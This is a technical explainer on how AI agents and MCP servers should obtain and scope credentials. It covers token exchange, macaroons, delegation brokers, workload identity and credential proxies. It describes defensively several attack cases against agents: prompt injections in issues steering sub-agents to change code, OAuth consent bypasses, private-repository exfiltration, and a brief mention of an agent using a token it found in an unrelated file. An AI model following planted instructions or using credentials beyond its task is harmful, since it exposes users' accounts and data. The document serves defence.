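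A consent page alone is not enough. The payments company Square had one on its MCP server, and Obsidian Security got past it. An attacker could start a login, approve the consent page, copy the link to Square's authorization server, and send it to the victim. If the victim had used Square's MCP server before, one click gave the attacker a working token with access to transaction history and bank account details. The remedy is to tie the login to the browser that gave consent. The server sets a cookie only after approval and refuses to finish a login in a browser without it. Square first tried restricting the return addresses that applications could register, but the attack still worked through applications registered before the change. The affected companies had fixed the flaws by late September 2025, and the MCP guidance incorporated the lessons in November.

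It's hard to know how many servers remain exposed. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers on the public internet that use OAuth. They found that 81 connected onward to another service, 114 let an anonymous applicant register any return address, and 72 did not show the return address when asking for approval. These conditions contribute to the attack, but the study did not count how many servers met all four conditions. It also tested only servers that allowed automatic registration, so the figures do not describe MCP servers in general.

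The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic client registration, though servers may still offer it for compatibility. The preferred replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, which describes an application and whose web address serves as the application's ID. The proxy can identify the domain behind a request from that address. An attacker can publish such a document too, so a proxy that accepts applications from any domain still has to ask the user about each one. When Obsidian Security checked, only 3 of 78 authorization servers supported these documents.

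### The case for passthrough

Developers who forward tokens often know about the ban. The open-source project rmcp-openapi-server takes the published description of an existing API, offers each operation as an MCP tool, and forwards tokens when it relays the calls. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue on the project's tracker, acknowledges that this breaks the rules, then describes a problem with each alternative.

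The issue's strongest point is that passthrough keeps each user's own permissions in force at the downstream API. If the MCP server used one shared service account instead, the API could no longer distinguish users, and one user might reach records meant for another. A developer who responds to the ban by setting up a shared account has therefore probably made things worse. But a separate downstream token for each user preserves the same permissions as passthrough. The issue also claims that passthrough preserves the audit trail, which is only partly true because the log identifies the user but not the server.

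The complaint is stronger when it comes to storing separate tokens for each user. A server that keeps refresh tokens for a thousand users is an attractive target, and an attacker who breaks in can access all their accounts, including those of people who haven't used the server for months. If the server only forwards tokens, the attacker can access only the accounts of people who use it during the break-in. Passthrough is better in this respect, as long as the forwarded tokens are short-lived and the server doesn't log them.

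Companies can reduce the number of token stores. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a system in production at a large company, where one gateway stands in front of dozens of MCP servers. The gateway handles logins, keeps and refreshes the tokens, and issues tokens that the servers only need to verify with a shared library. To add a server, a team registers it and includes the library. This answers the objection that every server would have to build its own OAuth system, at least for organisations able to run a gateway. The paper reports no security measurements, and one break-in at a central gateway exposes many users.

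The developer peteski22 defends passthrough for thin proxies in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, comparing them to API gateways, which routinely check a token's issuer, audience and expiry before forwarding it. These checks protect the API from bad tokens, but they don't protect the user from the proxy. In peteski22's sample code, the proxy verifies that the token's audience is the downstream API, which confirms that the token will work there for anyone who copies it. This hardly matters for a company's gateway, which normally has the same owner as the API behind it, but an MCP server may belong to a stranger. Where one organisation runs both the MCP server and the API, the security argument for the ban is weaker and mostly concerns logging and the ability to add controls later, but the specification makes no exception.

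peteski22 also asks why anyone would trust an MCP server with a user's data and not with a token. The difference is in how much each one exposes. In the running example, the call exposes a list of public issues, while the token exposes every private repository as well.

The last complaint is that the specification banned the common method without providing a standard replacement. This was largely fair when the June 2025 revision was current. peteski22 points out that the official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers all took a fixed credential at start-up. This doesn't break the ban, but it suggests that developers who can't forward a token may fall back on standing permissions.

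The November 2025 revision added a partial solution called URL mode elicitation. The MCP server sends the user a web address, the user opens it in a browser and approves the server's access to the downstream service, and the server gets its own token. The objection in the rmcp-openapi-server issue, that MCP has no way to run an interactive login, is therefore out of date.

An agent that runs at night has no user present to log in through a browser. A user can approve the server beforehand and let it keep a refresh token, but this brings back the token store. Passthrough doesn't solve this case either, because the unattended agent must first get a user's token from somewhere. Many company networks also block the outside login pages that the browser method needs. For them, the more likely replacement is token exchange, in which the server trades the token it received for a downstream one without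 involving the user again. According to the rmcp-openapi-server issue, most APIs don't support token exchange. The specification still leaves much of this to whoever runs the servers. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a security vendor's review of the July revision, lists delegation, per-request authorization and audit among the things the specification does not cover.

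## How can a tool act for a user without receiving the user's token?

A tool that acts for a user needs its own token, and the authorization server that issues it needs evidence that the user agrees. The simplest evidence is the user's click on an approval screen. The server can also accept a token the user has already obtained, or a signed statement from the user's employer, without interrupting the user.

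### The user approves the tool separately

In the running example, the MCP server registers with GitHub as an OAuth application of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) sets out how URL mode elicitation lets the user approve it in the middle of a task:

1. The assistant calls the issue-listing tool, using its token for the MCP server.
2. The server has no GitHub token for this user, so it returns an error with a web address on its own site.
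3. The assistant shows the user the full address and asks before opening it.
4. The browser opens the page. The server checks that the person in the browser is the user who made the call, then redirects to GitHub.
5. The user approves the MCP server on GitHub's screen. GitHub returns a code, which the server exchanges for a GitHub token.
6. The server stores that token under the user's identity, and the assistant repeats the call.

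The GitHub token never passes through the assistant or the model's context. According to the hosting company Vercel, the July 2026 revision of the specification keeps this method for credentials and outside approvals. However, developers' choices depend on what each client supports.

The check in step 4 prevents a phishing attack. Suppose an attacker has an ordinary account on the same MCP server. The attacker starts a connection to GitHub, receives the web address and sends it to a colleague, who approves the request believing it is for their own account. Without the check, the server stores the colleague's GitHub token under the attacker's identity, and the attacker's agent can read the colleague's repositories. Every token in this attack has the right audience. To prevent the attack, the server must confirm that the same person started and approved the connection, which it can do by comparing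 the user named in the assistant's token with the user logged in to the browser.

Separate approval ensures that the token has the right audience and gives GitHub a record of the MCP server, but it does less to limit the token's scope. The user approves once, usually on the first call, so the server's developers have an incentive to request any permissions that later tasks might need. The server must also store the resulting tokens.

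### Trading one token for another

With token exchange, the server can get a downstream token for each call and doesn't need to store any. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published the method in 2020 as RFC 8693.

Suppose the user's company runs its own code host, and one authorization server issues tokens for both the code host and the MCP server. The assistant calls the MCP server with a token like the sample shown earlier, except that it permits writing issues as well as reading them. The MCP server sends this request to the authorization server, along with its own client credential (real values are longer):

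```
grant_type    = token-exchange
subject_token = <the token the assistant sent>
actor_token   = <a token that identifies the MCP server>
resource      = example-code-host
scope         = issues:read
```

The authorization server checks both tokens, applies its policy and returns a new token:

```
{
  "iss": "example-authorization-server",
  "sub": "user-5127",
  "aud": "example-code-host",
  "scope": "issues:read",
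  "iat": 1796461500,
  "exp": 1796461560,
  "act": { "sub": "example-mcp-server" }
}
```

The user is the same, but the audience is now the code host, the permission to write is gone, and the token expires after one minute.

The "act" field, short for actor, records who is using the user's authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of result. In *delegation*, the token names both the user and the actor, as above, so the code host can log both and can refuse the MCP server an operation it would allow the user. In *impersonation*, the token names only the user, so the code host can't distinguish the MCP server's calls from the user's own. The authorization server chooses between them, but a request without an actor token can only produce impersonation. The incoming token may also contain a "may_act" field, which names the party allowed to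 act for the user.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token. The scope parameter is optional, and the standard doesn't require the new token to permit less than the old one or to expire sooner. In both examples in its appendix, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires later, by 50 minutes in one and 59 in the other. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from a company that makes authorization software, warns that the standard leaves out details that a secure implementation needs. If a company's policy copies the scope across, the new token is still issued for a more appropriate audience, but a misled agent can do as much damage as before.

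Whoever runs the authorization server also decides whether and how clients must authenticate. If the server accepts exchange requests from anyone, a thief can trade one stolen token for tokens to other services, which would undo some of the protection that the audience field provides.

### An employer vouches for the user

An authorization server will only exchange a token it trusts. GitHub has no reason to trust one issued by an unknown organisation's authorization server, so plain token exchange works best inside one organisation.

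Many companies already have a relationship that crosses this boundary. Their employees log in to outside services through an identity provider, a central login service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, and each outside service accepts the provider's statement of who the employee is. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend this arrangement from logins to access between applications. Okta's product for it is called Cross App Access. In the draft's example, a wiki needs an employee's messages from a chat service:

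1. The employee logs in to the wiki through the identity provider. The wiki receives an ID token, a signed statement of who logged in.
2. The wiki sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests access to the chat service, with the scopes it wants.
3. The provider checks the administrator's policy and returns an identity assertion grant. This is a signed token whose audience is the chat service's authorization server, and it may contain fewer scopes than the wiki requested.
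4. The wiki presents the grant to that authorization server, together with its own client credential. The server applies its own policy, which can narrow the access again, and issues an ordinary access token.
5. The wiki calls the chat service's API.

The employee never sees an approval screen for the chat service. A stolen grant is useless without the wiki's client credential, because the authorization server must check that the client presenting the grant is the one named in it. The access token from step 4 has no such protection unless the chat service adds it. If the chat service's ordinary scope strings are too coarse, the grant can also carry structured details, such as permission to read messages in particular channels.

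The IETF document is still a draft. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November unless a newer version replaced it. But companies have already adopted the method, and Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that the MCP extension based on it was stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Model Context Protocol lists Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients that support it, and Atlassian, Figma and Linear among the servers. The extension is optional and off by default.

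In that extension, the assistant replaces the wiki and the MCP server replaces the chat service, so the grant covers the assistant's access to the MCP server. An MCP server could use the same method to call other services, but the employee would have to log in to the MCP server too, because it can't reuse the assistant's ID token. The identity provider must reject an ID token that it issued to a different application.

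The administrator's policy limits access according to the employee's groups and role, but a role covers far more than any one task. In Okta's example, a password-reset agent tells the identity provider that a user has just authorised it, and receives a five-minute token for that task alone. The provider can verify the login and the agent's registration but not that the user asked for a password reset, and a prompt injection could produce the same request.

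Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients, which is true of new grants but not necessarily of access tokens already issued. In the IETF draft's example, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If an administrator removes an employee at noon, a token issued at 11:59 a.m. works until 11:59 a.m. the next day, unless the service that issued it cancels it or sets a shorter lifetime. Parecki and colleagues advise services not to issue refresh tokens in exchange for a grant, so the application needs a valid grant each time it requests a new access token.

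### What the tool still has to store

These designs differ most in what an attacker finds after breaking into the tool's server. Suppose the attacker controls it for one day:

| Design | What the server keeps between calls | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Token passthrough | No user tokens | Those who call that day |
| Separate approval | A downstream token for each user, often with a refresh token | Everyone who has connected |
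| Token exchange | Its own client credential | Those who call that day |
| Identity assertion grant | Its client credentials, and sometimes a refresh token from the identity provider for each user | Those who log in that day, or everyone whose refresh token it holds |

An attacker who compromises a tool's server can reach the same users' accounts with token exchange as with passthrough, but usually gets less access to each one, because the exchange policy limits what that server can obtain.

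Separate approval has the worst result in the table, and it is the method MCP documents for services outside the company. The server is explicitly responsible for storing the tokens. The Drift theft showed that one break-in at such a store can expose many organisations. Refresh tokens at a hosted server normally work only with the server's client credential, but an attacker who breaks into the server may well find both.

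A stored refresh token is also a standing permission, even if the assistant's own token for the MCP server is short-lived. The July 2026 revision describes how MCP clients can request refresh tokens too, and Tabata connects this with agents that keep working long after the user's last interaction. The authorization server may refuse to issue them. MCP requires it to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are applications, such as desktop programs, that can't keep a secret. Hosted MCP servers usually can keep a secret, so this rule generally doesn't protect the large stores of refresh tokens they hold.

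A refresh token from the identity provider is somewhat safer. The provider checks the administrator's policy each time the application uses the token to request a grant, so the administrator can stop all new access by blocking the application at the provider. With separate approval, the administrator may have to find and revoke each user's connection at each downstream service.

### Carrying the purpose through a chain of services

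A request inside a company may pass through several services. Suppose a support agent requests a refund of 40 euros on order 1182. The order service calls the payment service, which calls the accounting service. With token exchange, the payment service receives a token that identifies the user and shows that the order service may issue refunds, but doesn't specify which refund the user requested, so an attacker who controls the order service could refund any order.

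The IETF's OAuth working group has drafted transaction tokens for this situation. When the request enters the company's systems, a token service issues a short-lived signed token. It contains the user's identity, a unique transaction number, the purpose, and the details that must not change, in this case the order and the amount. Each service passes the token along unchanged. The payment service can check the refund request against the signed details and reject it if the order is different or the amount is larger.

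Passing a token along unchanged resembles token passthrough, except that every service in the chain belongs to the token's audience. That audience is a *trust domain*, a group of services under common control, and services outside it should reject the token. Each service must also prove its own identity to the next, so a caller can't get access with the token alone. A copied token is of little use because it covers only one transaction and expires quickly.

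For the same reason, transaction tokens don't help an outside company's MCP server reach GitHub, which still requires its own token. They also can't correct a bad request. If a prompt injection makes the support agent request a refund on the wrong order, the token will record that order, and the details will match when each service checks them.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

An agent often gives part of its job to a second agent, called a sub-agent, with its own instructions and context. In the running example, the assistant fixing the failing build starts a sub-agent to search the open issues for clues. The assistant's token lets it change the repository's code, but the sub-agent only needs to read the issues, which strangers wrote.

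If the sub-agent inherits the assistant's token, which is the easiest setup, an instruction planted in an issue can lead to a change in the code. Because both agents use the same credential, an investigator can't tell their actions apart in the code host's log, and nobody can revoke the sub-agent's access without stopping the assistant. If the token is sender-constrained, the sub-agent also needs the assistant's private key, and each additional copy of the key weakens the binding.

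Surapani and colleagues describe well-formed delegation as a chain in which authority can only shrink on its way from the user through the agents to the tool. Token exchange can produce such a chain. The sub-agent gets its own token with a smaller scope, and the "act" field nests one actor inside another:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "issue-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-assistant" }
}
```

The outer name is the current actor, and the inner one is the agent that delegated to it. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as history. The nested names help an investigator, but the code host can't use them to limit what the sub-agent does, so that limit has to be in the scope.

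### How a macaroon narrows at each hop

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced the macaroon, a credential whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting a server.

It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a code host accepts macaroons and keeps a secret key K:

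```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon-81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = web-shop")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read-issues")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time before 09:10")
```

The code host computes s0 and s1 and gives the assistant a macaroon consisting of the identifier, the repository condition and s1. Before starting the sub-agent, the assistant's application adds two more conditions, using each code as the key for the next. The sub-agent receives the identifier, all three conditions and s3, but not the earlier codes.

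When the sub-agent makes a request, the code host recomputes the sequence from K, compares the result with s3, and checks that the request meets every condition. The sub-agent can't remove the time limit, because the remaining conditions would only be valid with s2, which it can't derive from s3. It can add a condition using s3 alone, so each hop can only keep or reduce the authority it received.

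The application still has to add the conditions, and it should do so in ordinary code, since a model that has read a planted instruction might leave them out. It also has to keep the original, broader macaroon away from the sub-agent. If the application and sub-agent run on one machine with access to the same files, the sub-agent may find the original, as the agent at PocketOS found a token in a file unrelated to its task. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, usable by anyone who obtains it, unless one of its conditions requires proof of the holder's identity.

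### A broker that assumes the model is hijacked

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combine these ideas in an authorization broker, a program between the agents and their tools. They ask whether an agent can exceed the authority delegated to it when an attacker fully controls every model's output.

Each agent first proves its identity to the broker, as the next section explains. To delegate a task, an agent asks the broker for a new token for the sub-agent. The broker limits the token to that task, gives it a short lifetime and binds it to the sub-agent's identity. Only the agent a token is bound to can delegate it further. As with macaroons, delegation can add conditions but not remove them, although here the broker holds the key and creates each token itself. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks the signature, revocation status, identity and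 conditions, then logs the chain of delegation.

The researchers compared this with a default set-up where all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what is allowed. They tried four attacks: getting an agent to misuse its authority, replaying a stolen token, escalating an agent's privileges, and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the default and failed against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a condition or using the child of a revoked token, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

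A simulation of 2,000 delegations used an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an inherited token, compared with 1.5 on average with the broker.

The 1.5 figure is less impressive than it looks because it is simply the average size of the sub-tasks in the simulation. More usefully, the simulation showed that the sub-agent's access depended on its task and didn't change with the number of tools in the environment. The tests didn't use a language model, so they don't show whether anyone can identify the one or two actions that a real sub-task needs. The broker also can't stop misuse within the delegated scope. If the coding assistant is allowed to change one repository, an injected instruction can still make it add malicious code there.

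In one test, as the researchers expected, binding did not stop an attacker who could present the victim's identity from using a stolen token. On a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange about 5.4. These times are negligible compared with a model's response time, but a broker on another machine would add network delay. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

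Dantuluri and Sundi also ran LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a scripted agent, and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three narrows or checks delegated authority, and none claims to be an authorization system. They also analysed the July 2026 MCP specification, which they credit with short-lived tokens and audience limits. However, it has no rule for narrowing a token between agents and no record of one agent delegating to another. One of their tables gives MCP partial credit for revocation, while another gives it none.

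### Revoking a chain

Revocation is easiest when every call passes through one place. The broker handles each call and has a record of each token's history, so it rejects any token descended from a revoked one. A code host can likewise revoke a macaroon it issued, along with every narrowed copy, by refusing the identifier they all contain.

Token exchange has no such link. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event and leave each implementation to decide whether revoking the old token affects the new one. Suppose every token expires an hour after it is issued. At 09:04 the MCP server exchanges the assistant's token for one that works until 10:04, and at 09:05 the user revokes the assistant's token. If the authorization server checks only the token being exchanged, the MCP server can make another exchange at 10:03 and pass a sub-agent a token that works until 11:03. Each further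 exchange can extend access by almost another hour.

An authorization server can prevent this build-up by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces. The whole chain then ends when the assistant's original token expires. To end the chain as soon as the user revokes access, the services have to check with the authorization server on each call, so they stop working if that server is unavailable.

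## How is a credential issued at the moment of a request?

Suppose the user asks the coding assistant to fix the failing build in one repository, web-shop. With just-in-time provisioning, the assistant's application gets access in seven steps:

1. *Identity.* The application presents its bootstrap identity to the issuer.
2. *Request.* The application names the task (fix the build, for user 5127), the actions (read the build logs, change code, open a pull request) and the resource (web-shop).
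3. *Decision.* The issuer checks that this agent may act for this user, that the user may change web-shop, and that company policy permits the actions. It can also ask a person to approve.
4. *Creation.* The issuer obtains a token from GitHub with only those permissions.
5. *Delivery.* The issuer gives the token to the application, or to a broker that attaches it to the application's requests.
6. *Logging.* The issuer records the request, the decision and an identifier for the token, but not the token itself.
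7. *End.* The token expires, or the issuer revokes it when the task is finished.

In step 2, a model that has read a planted instruction could ask for access to a private repository and give a plausible reason. The issuer therefore has to check the request against something the model didn't write, such as a fixed policy or the user's own message.

### Proving identity without a stored secret

An agent needs a credential before it can ask for one. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose a bootstrap identity that grants no access by itself, but the agent still has to obtain that identity somehow. If an administrator puts a password for the issuer in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can request credentials as the agent.

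Workload identity avoids the stored password. A workload is a running program, and the platform that runs it can already identify it. The IETF's *Workload Identity* (2026) describes a pattern in which the platform signs a statement about the workload, and the workload exchanges that statement for access to other services.

SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. On a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, it works roughly as follows:

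1. A SPIRE helper program starts on the machine and obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine.
2. The helper sends the document to the SPIRE server, which checks it with AWS and gives the helper an identity.
3. The assistant's application starts and asks the helper for its own identity, without presenting a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties, such as the user account it runs under.
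5. If the properties match those an administrator registered, the helper returns a signed identity document.

The SPIFFE standard forbids the interface in step 3 from requiring callers to authenticate, because it assumes a new workload has no secret yet. Identity checks rely on AWS and the operating system instead. Where no platform can confirm a machine's identity, an administrator can give the helper a join token. This is still a stored secret, but it works only once.

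An identity document is either a certificate with a private key, which lets the issuer require proof that the caller has the key, or a bearer token in JWT format.

The large cloud platforms have their own equivalents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lists EKS Pod Identity on AWS, Microsoft Entra Workload ID and Google's Workload Identity Federation for GKE, and recommends giving every agent a separate identity so that each one is distinguishable in the provider's logs. Issuers have started to accept these identities directly. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Vault, a widely used program for storing and issuing credentials, has accepted SPIFFE identities since version 1.21.

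All of this depends on control of the machines. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often work across organisations that don't share such control. *AIP* (2026) adds that SPIRE needs its own servers, and that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly. The delay is less of a problem for workloads registered in advance, because the helper fetches their identities early and keeps them ready. A sub-agent that runs inside the assistant's own process gets the same identity as the assistant, because the operating system treats them as one process.

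Workload identity also can't show whether someone has misled the model, because a hijacked assistant is still the registered program on the registered machine. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that SPIFFE handles only authentication, and that authorization requires a policy engine and separate credentials.

### Fixing the build with a GitHub App token

A GitHub App is a program registered with GitHub under its own name. The owner of an account installs it and chooses which repositories it can reach. In this example the issuer is the app and holds its private key. To get a token for the build fix, the issuer signs a short statement with that key and sends GitHub this request:

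```
POST /app/installations/1/access_tokens
{
  "repositories": ["web-shop"],
  "permissions": {
    "actions": "read",
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

GitHub returns an installation token that lets the agent read web-shop's build logs, change its code and open pull requests. The token doesn't cover the user's 48 private repositories.

Both fields in the request are optional. According to GitHub, a token requested without "repositories" can access every repository in the installation, and one requested without "permissions" gets all of the app's permissions. If the owner installed the app on all 50 repositories and the issuer's code omits "repositories", the token can access the private ones again.

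The token expires after an hour. The request has no field for a shorter lifetime, but GitHub has a separate call for revoking a token early. Because it is a bearer token, anyone who steals a copy can use it from any machine until it expires or is revoked.

The permissions are also fairly coarse. Write access to "contents" covers commits, branches, releases and merges, and it can't be limited to one branch. Files that define automated runs have their own permission, "workflows", which the request above doesn't include. If a mistake in one of those files breaks the build, the assistant can't fix it until the application has asked the issuer for a second token. The issuer decides on that access separately.

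An installation token carries the app's permissions rather than the user's, so GitHub will accept a change to web-shop even if the user has no right to make one. The issuer therefore has to check the user's rights in step 3. Alternatively, an app can exchange a user's token for one limited to named repositories and permissions. This keeps the user's limits in force, but the issuer must then handle the user's broader token.

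### AWS sessions and database accounts

AWS issues temporary credentials through a call named AssumeRole. A role is a named set of permissions that an approved caller can take on for a while. The caller may also attach a session policy, and the session gets only the permissions that appear in both:

```
session permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy
```

In an example from AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a role can list, read, write and delete the files in one storage bucket. The session policy allows only the first three operations, so the session can't delete files. A session policy can't grant permissions that the role lacks.

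The session policy is optional, and AWS ignores the caller's previous permissions once the caller has assumed the role. An agent that is allowed to call AssumeRole itself can therefore omit the session policy and receive all of the role's permissions. To prevent this, the issuer should make the call and pass only the resulting credentials to the agent. The bucket's owner can also forbid deletion in the bucket's policy, which overrides any permission to delete. AssumeRole limits session policies to 2,048 characters, which a list of a few dozen files could use up.

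Databases often accept only a username and password. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* describes how the company's product, Vault, can create a database account for each request. An administrator first writes a Vault role, which contains the database commands that create an account and give it permissions. When a program requests access under that role, Vault logs in to the database with its own powerful account, runs the commands and returns a new username and password. Because every request produces a different username, an investigator can trace a suspicious query to one instance of one program.

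Only the timing of the credential is just-in-time, because the administrator set its scope earlier, when writing the role. If the role grants read access to every table, an agent that needs one customer's record can read every table for the next hour. Vault also has "static roles", which return the current password of an existing account and change it on a schedule. This is key rotation for an account that has standing permission.

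| | GitHub installation token | AWS session | Database account from Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The issuer, in each request | The caller of AssumeRole, in each request | An administrator, in advance |
| Scope if nobody narrows it | Everything the installation has | Everything the role has | Everything the Vault role grants |
| Lifetime | One hour | Chosen in the request, within the role's limit | One hour in HashiCorp's example, renewable up to 24 |
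| What happens at expiry | GitHub rejects the token | AWS rejects the credentials | Vault has to remove the account |
| Standing access behind it | The app's private key | The caller's right to assume the role | Vault's own database account |

### Once per task or once per action

An issuer can create one credential for a whole task, such as fixing a broken build, or a new one for each step. One credential per task is simpler because the issuer decides only once, even though the agent may need dozens of calls to read logs, edit files and push changes. But until that credential expires, any call within its scope succeeds, including one that an attacker's planted instruction causes halfway through the task.

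If the issuer decides on each action, it sees the specific call before approving it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a token that names one agent, one action, one resource and one session. The token also has an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls, which can be as low as one. A gateway in front of the tools checks that each call matches the token and is within the limit.

The extra decisions take time, and they cost money if a language model helps make them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) measured a system that uses a model to work out which calls a task needs. The system cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. This cost applies once for each server involved in the task, however many calls follow.

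A single-use credential doesn't ensure that the action happens only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation doesn't reach the agent. The agent treats the transfer as failed and asks again. Since the first token is spent, the issuer creates a second one, and the user pays twice.

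The researchers tested how often agents repeat a request like this by running three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times per combination. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, including 58% of those where the confirmation was lost and 46% of those with a timeout. An issuer that tracked only individual tokens created a new token for every repeated proposal.

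The proposed remedy is for the issuer to keep a permanent record of the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. When a request is repeated, the issuer finds the existing record instead of issuing a new token. This prevented every duplicate in tests and took 0.92 milliseconds on average. The service that makes the payment must also recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result, because the issuer can't tell whether an interrupted call took effect.

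### Keeping the credential away from the agent

If the issuer delivers a token to the agent, the token may end up in an environment variable, a log or the model's context. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this usual arrangement "authorization by exposure". A credential broker, which runs outside the agent's environment, avoids this exposure. The agent sends its request without the real credential, and the broker attaches the credential and forwards the request.

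*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the coding assistant Claude Code works this way when it runs on the web. The assistant runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no GitHub token. Git, the program that uploads code changes, has only a limited credential for the broker. The broker checks this credential and the request, including whether the change is going to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token. The broker can therefore limit changes to one branch, a restriction that GitHub's own permissions don't offer.

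Other products differ mainly in where the broker runs. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes sandboxes that receive a placeholder, while a proxy on the host machine fetches the real credential when needed. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a separate container beside each agent holds the keys, limits the request rate and allows requests only to listed destinations.

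Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested whether code inside such a sandbox could find a credential. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker they tested. Their code made an authenticated call to GitHub, then searched for the token in its environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own outgoing request. It also called three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would send the token to the wrong place. All 16 checks had the intended result. One connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the key didn't leak. The tests did not include prompt injection or redirects, which might carry a credential to a different destination.

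Yu and colleagues distinguish between two goals an attacker may have, *extracting* a secret and *misusing* it. A broker prevents extraction through the model, because no instruction can make a model reveal a token that was never in its context or on its machine. The attacker also loses access when the agent's session ends, whereas a copied bearer token works elsewhere until it expires.

Misuse is still possible because the broker attaches the credential to any request it permits. If the broker held the user's classic token with the "repo" scope, it would authenticate both the requests in Invariant Labs' attack that read the private repositories and the one that publishes their contents. A list of permitted destinations wouldn't help, since the attack both reads the data from GitHub and publishes it there. To stop the attack, the token needs a narrower scope or the broker has to check which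 repository each request concerns.

Using a broker doesn't by itself make access just-in-time. Docker's proxy can wait to fetch a key from a password manager until a request needs it, but if the key is permanent and the proxy always attaches it, the agent still has a standing permission, even though it can't see the key.

SUDP, a protocol proposed by Yu and colleagues, adds user approval for each operation. The agent proposes an exact operation, the user signs it on a trusted device, and the broker uses the secret only for that operation. Yu and colleagues rated four existing secret managers and credential proxies and found that none ties the use of a secret to an operation the user approved. However, the protection depends on users reading what they sign, and Anthropic warns that people who constantly have to click "approve" stop paying attention.

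### When the issuer fails

An issuer needs longer-lived credentials of its own to give agents short-lived ones. The issuer in the build-fix example holds the GitHub App's private key, Vault has a powerful database account, and the SPIRE server has the keys that sign every identity. An attacker who takes over the issuer can keep creating new credentials, so their short lifetime offers no protection. The attacker is then limited only by the issuer's own access, such as the repositories on which the owner installed the app.

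Central credential stores are sometimes attacked. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues caution that the disclosure doesn't show that the intruder took or used every secret. HashiCorp recommends having Vault change the password of Vault's database account right after set-up, so that only Vault has the password and fewer people could misuse the account.

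The issuer can also stop working. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns that if SPIRE stops issuing identities, authentication fails across all the services that depend on it. Programs can keep using their existing credentials until those expire, but with a five-minute lifetime, every agent loses access within five minutes. Shorter lifetimes make a stolen credential less useful but an outage more disruptive. An organisation can keep an emergency key that bypasses the issuer, but that key is a standing permission and needs to be protected as one.

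*A bootstrap identity can be too powerful.* Cloud platforms often let administrators attach permissions directly to a machine's identity. If that identity can already read the customer database, an agent on the machine can read it without asking the issuer for a credential. Programs can usually fetch the machine's credentials from a local address called the metadata service, which is why Kenney and colleagues checked that their sandbox couldn't reach it. A SPIRE workload's registration can also be too broad. If an administrator identifies the assistant only by the user account it runs under, a malicious script that the assistant downloads and runs under that account gets the same identity.

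An issuer that approves every correctly formatted request produces a useful log but blocks nothing, and one that relies on false information isn't much better. Xu and colleagues ran 9,584 security tests against their system, and none led to an unsafe action when the information about tools and sources was correct. When they mislabelled tools that change data as read-only, 97.1% of the cases became unsafe. Treating outside content as if it came from the user made 94.1% unsafe, while leaving out the organisation's policy affected only 1.5%. Signatures didn't help, because they show that a label is unaltered, not that it was correct.

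Finally, access may outlast its expiry date. GitHub and AWS check the expiry of their own credentials, but a database account usually exists until someone removes it. Vault keeps a record called a lease for each account it creates and tries to remove the account when the lease ends. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, revoking the token an agent used to log in to Vault also revokes every lease created with it, which makes it convenient to clean up after a task.

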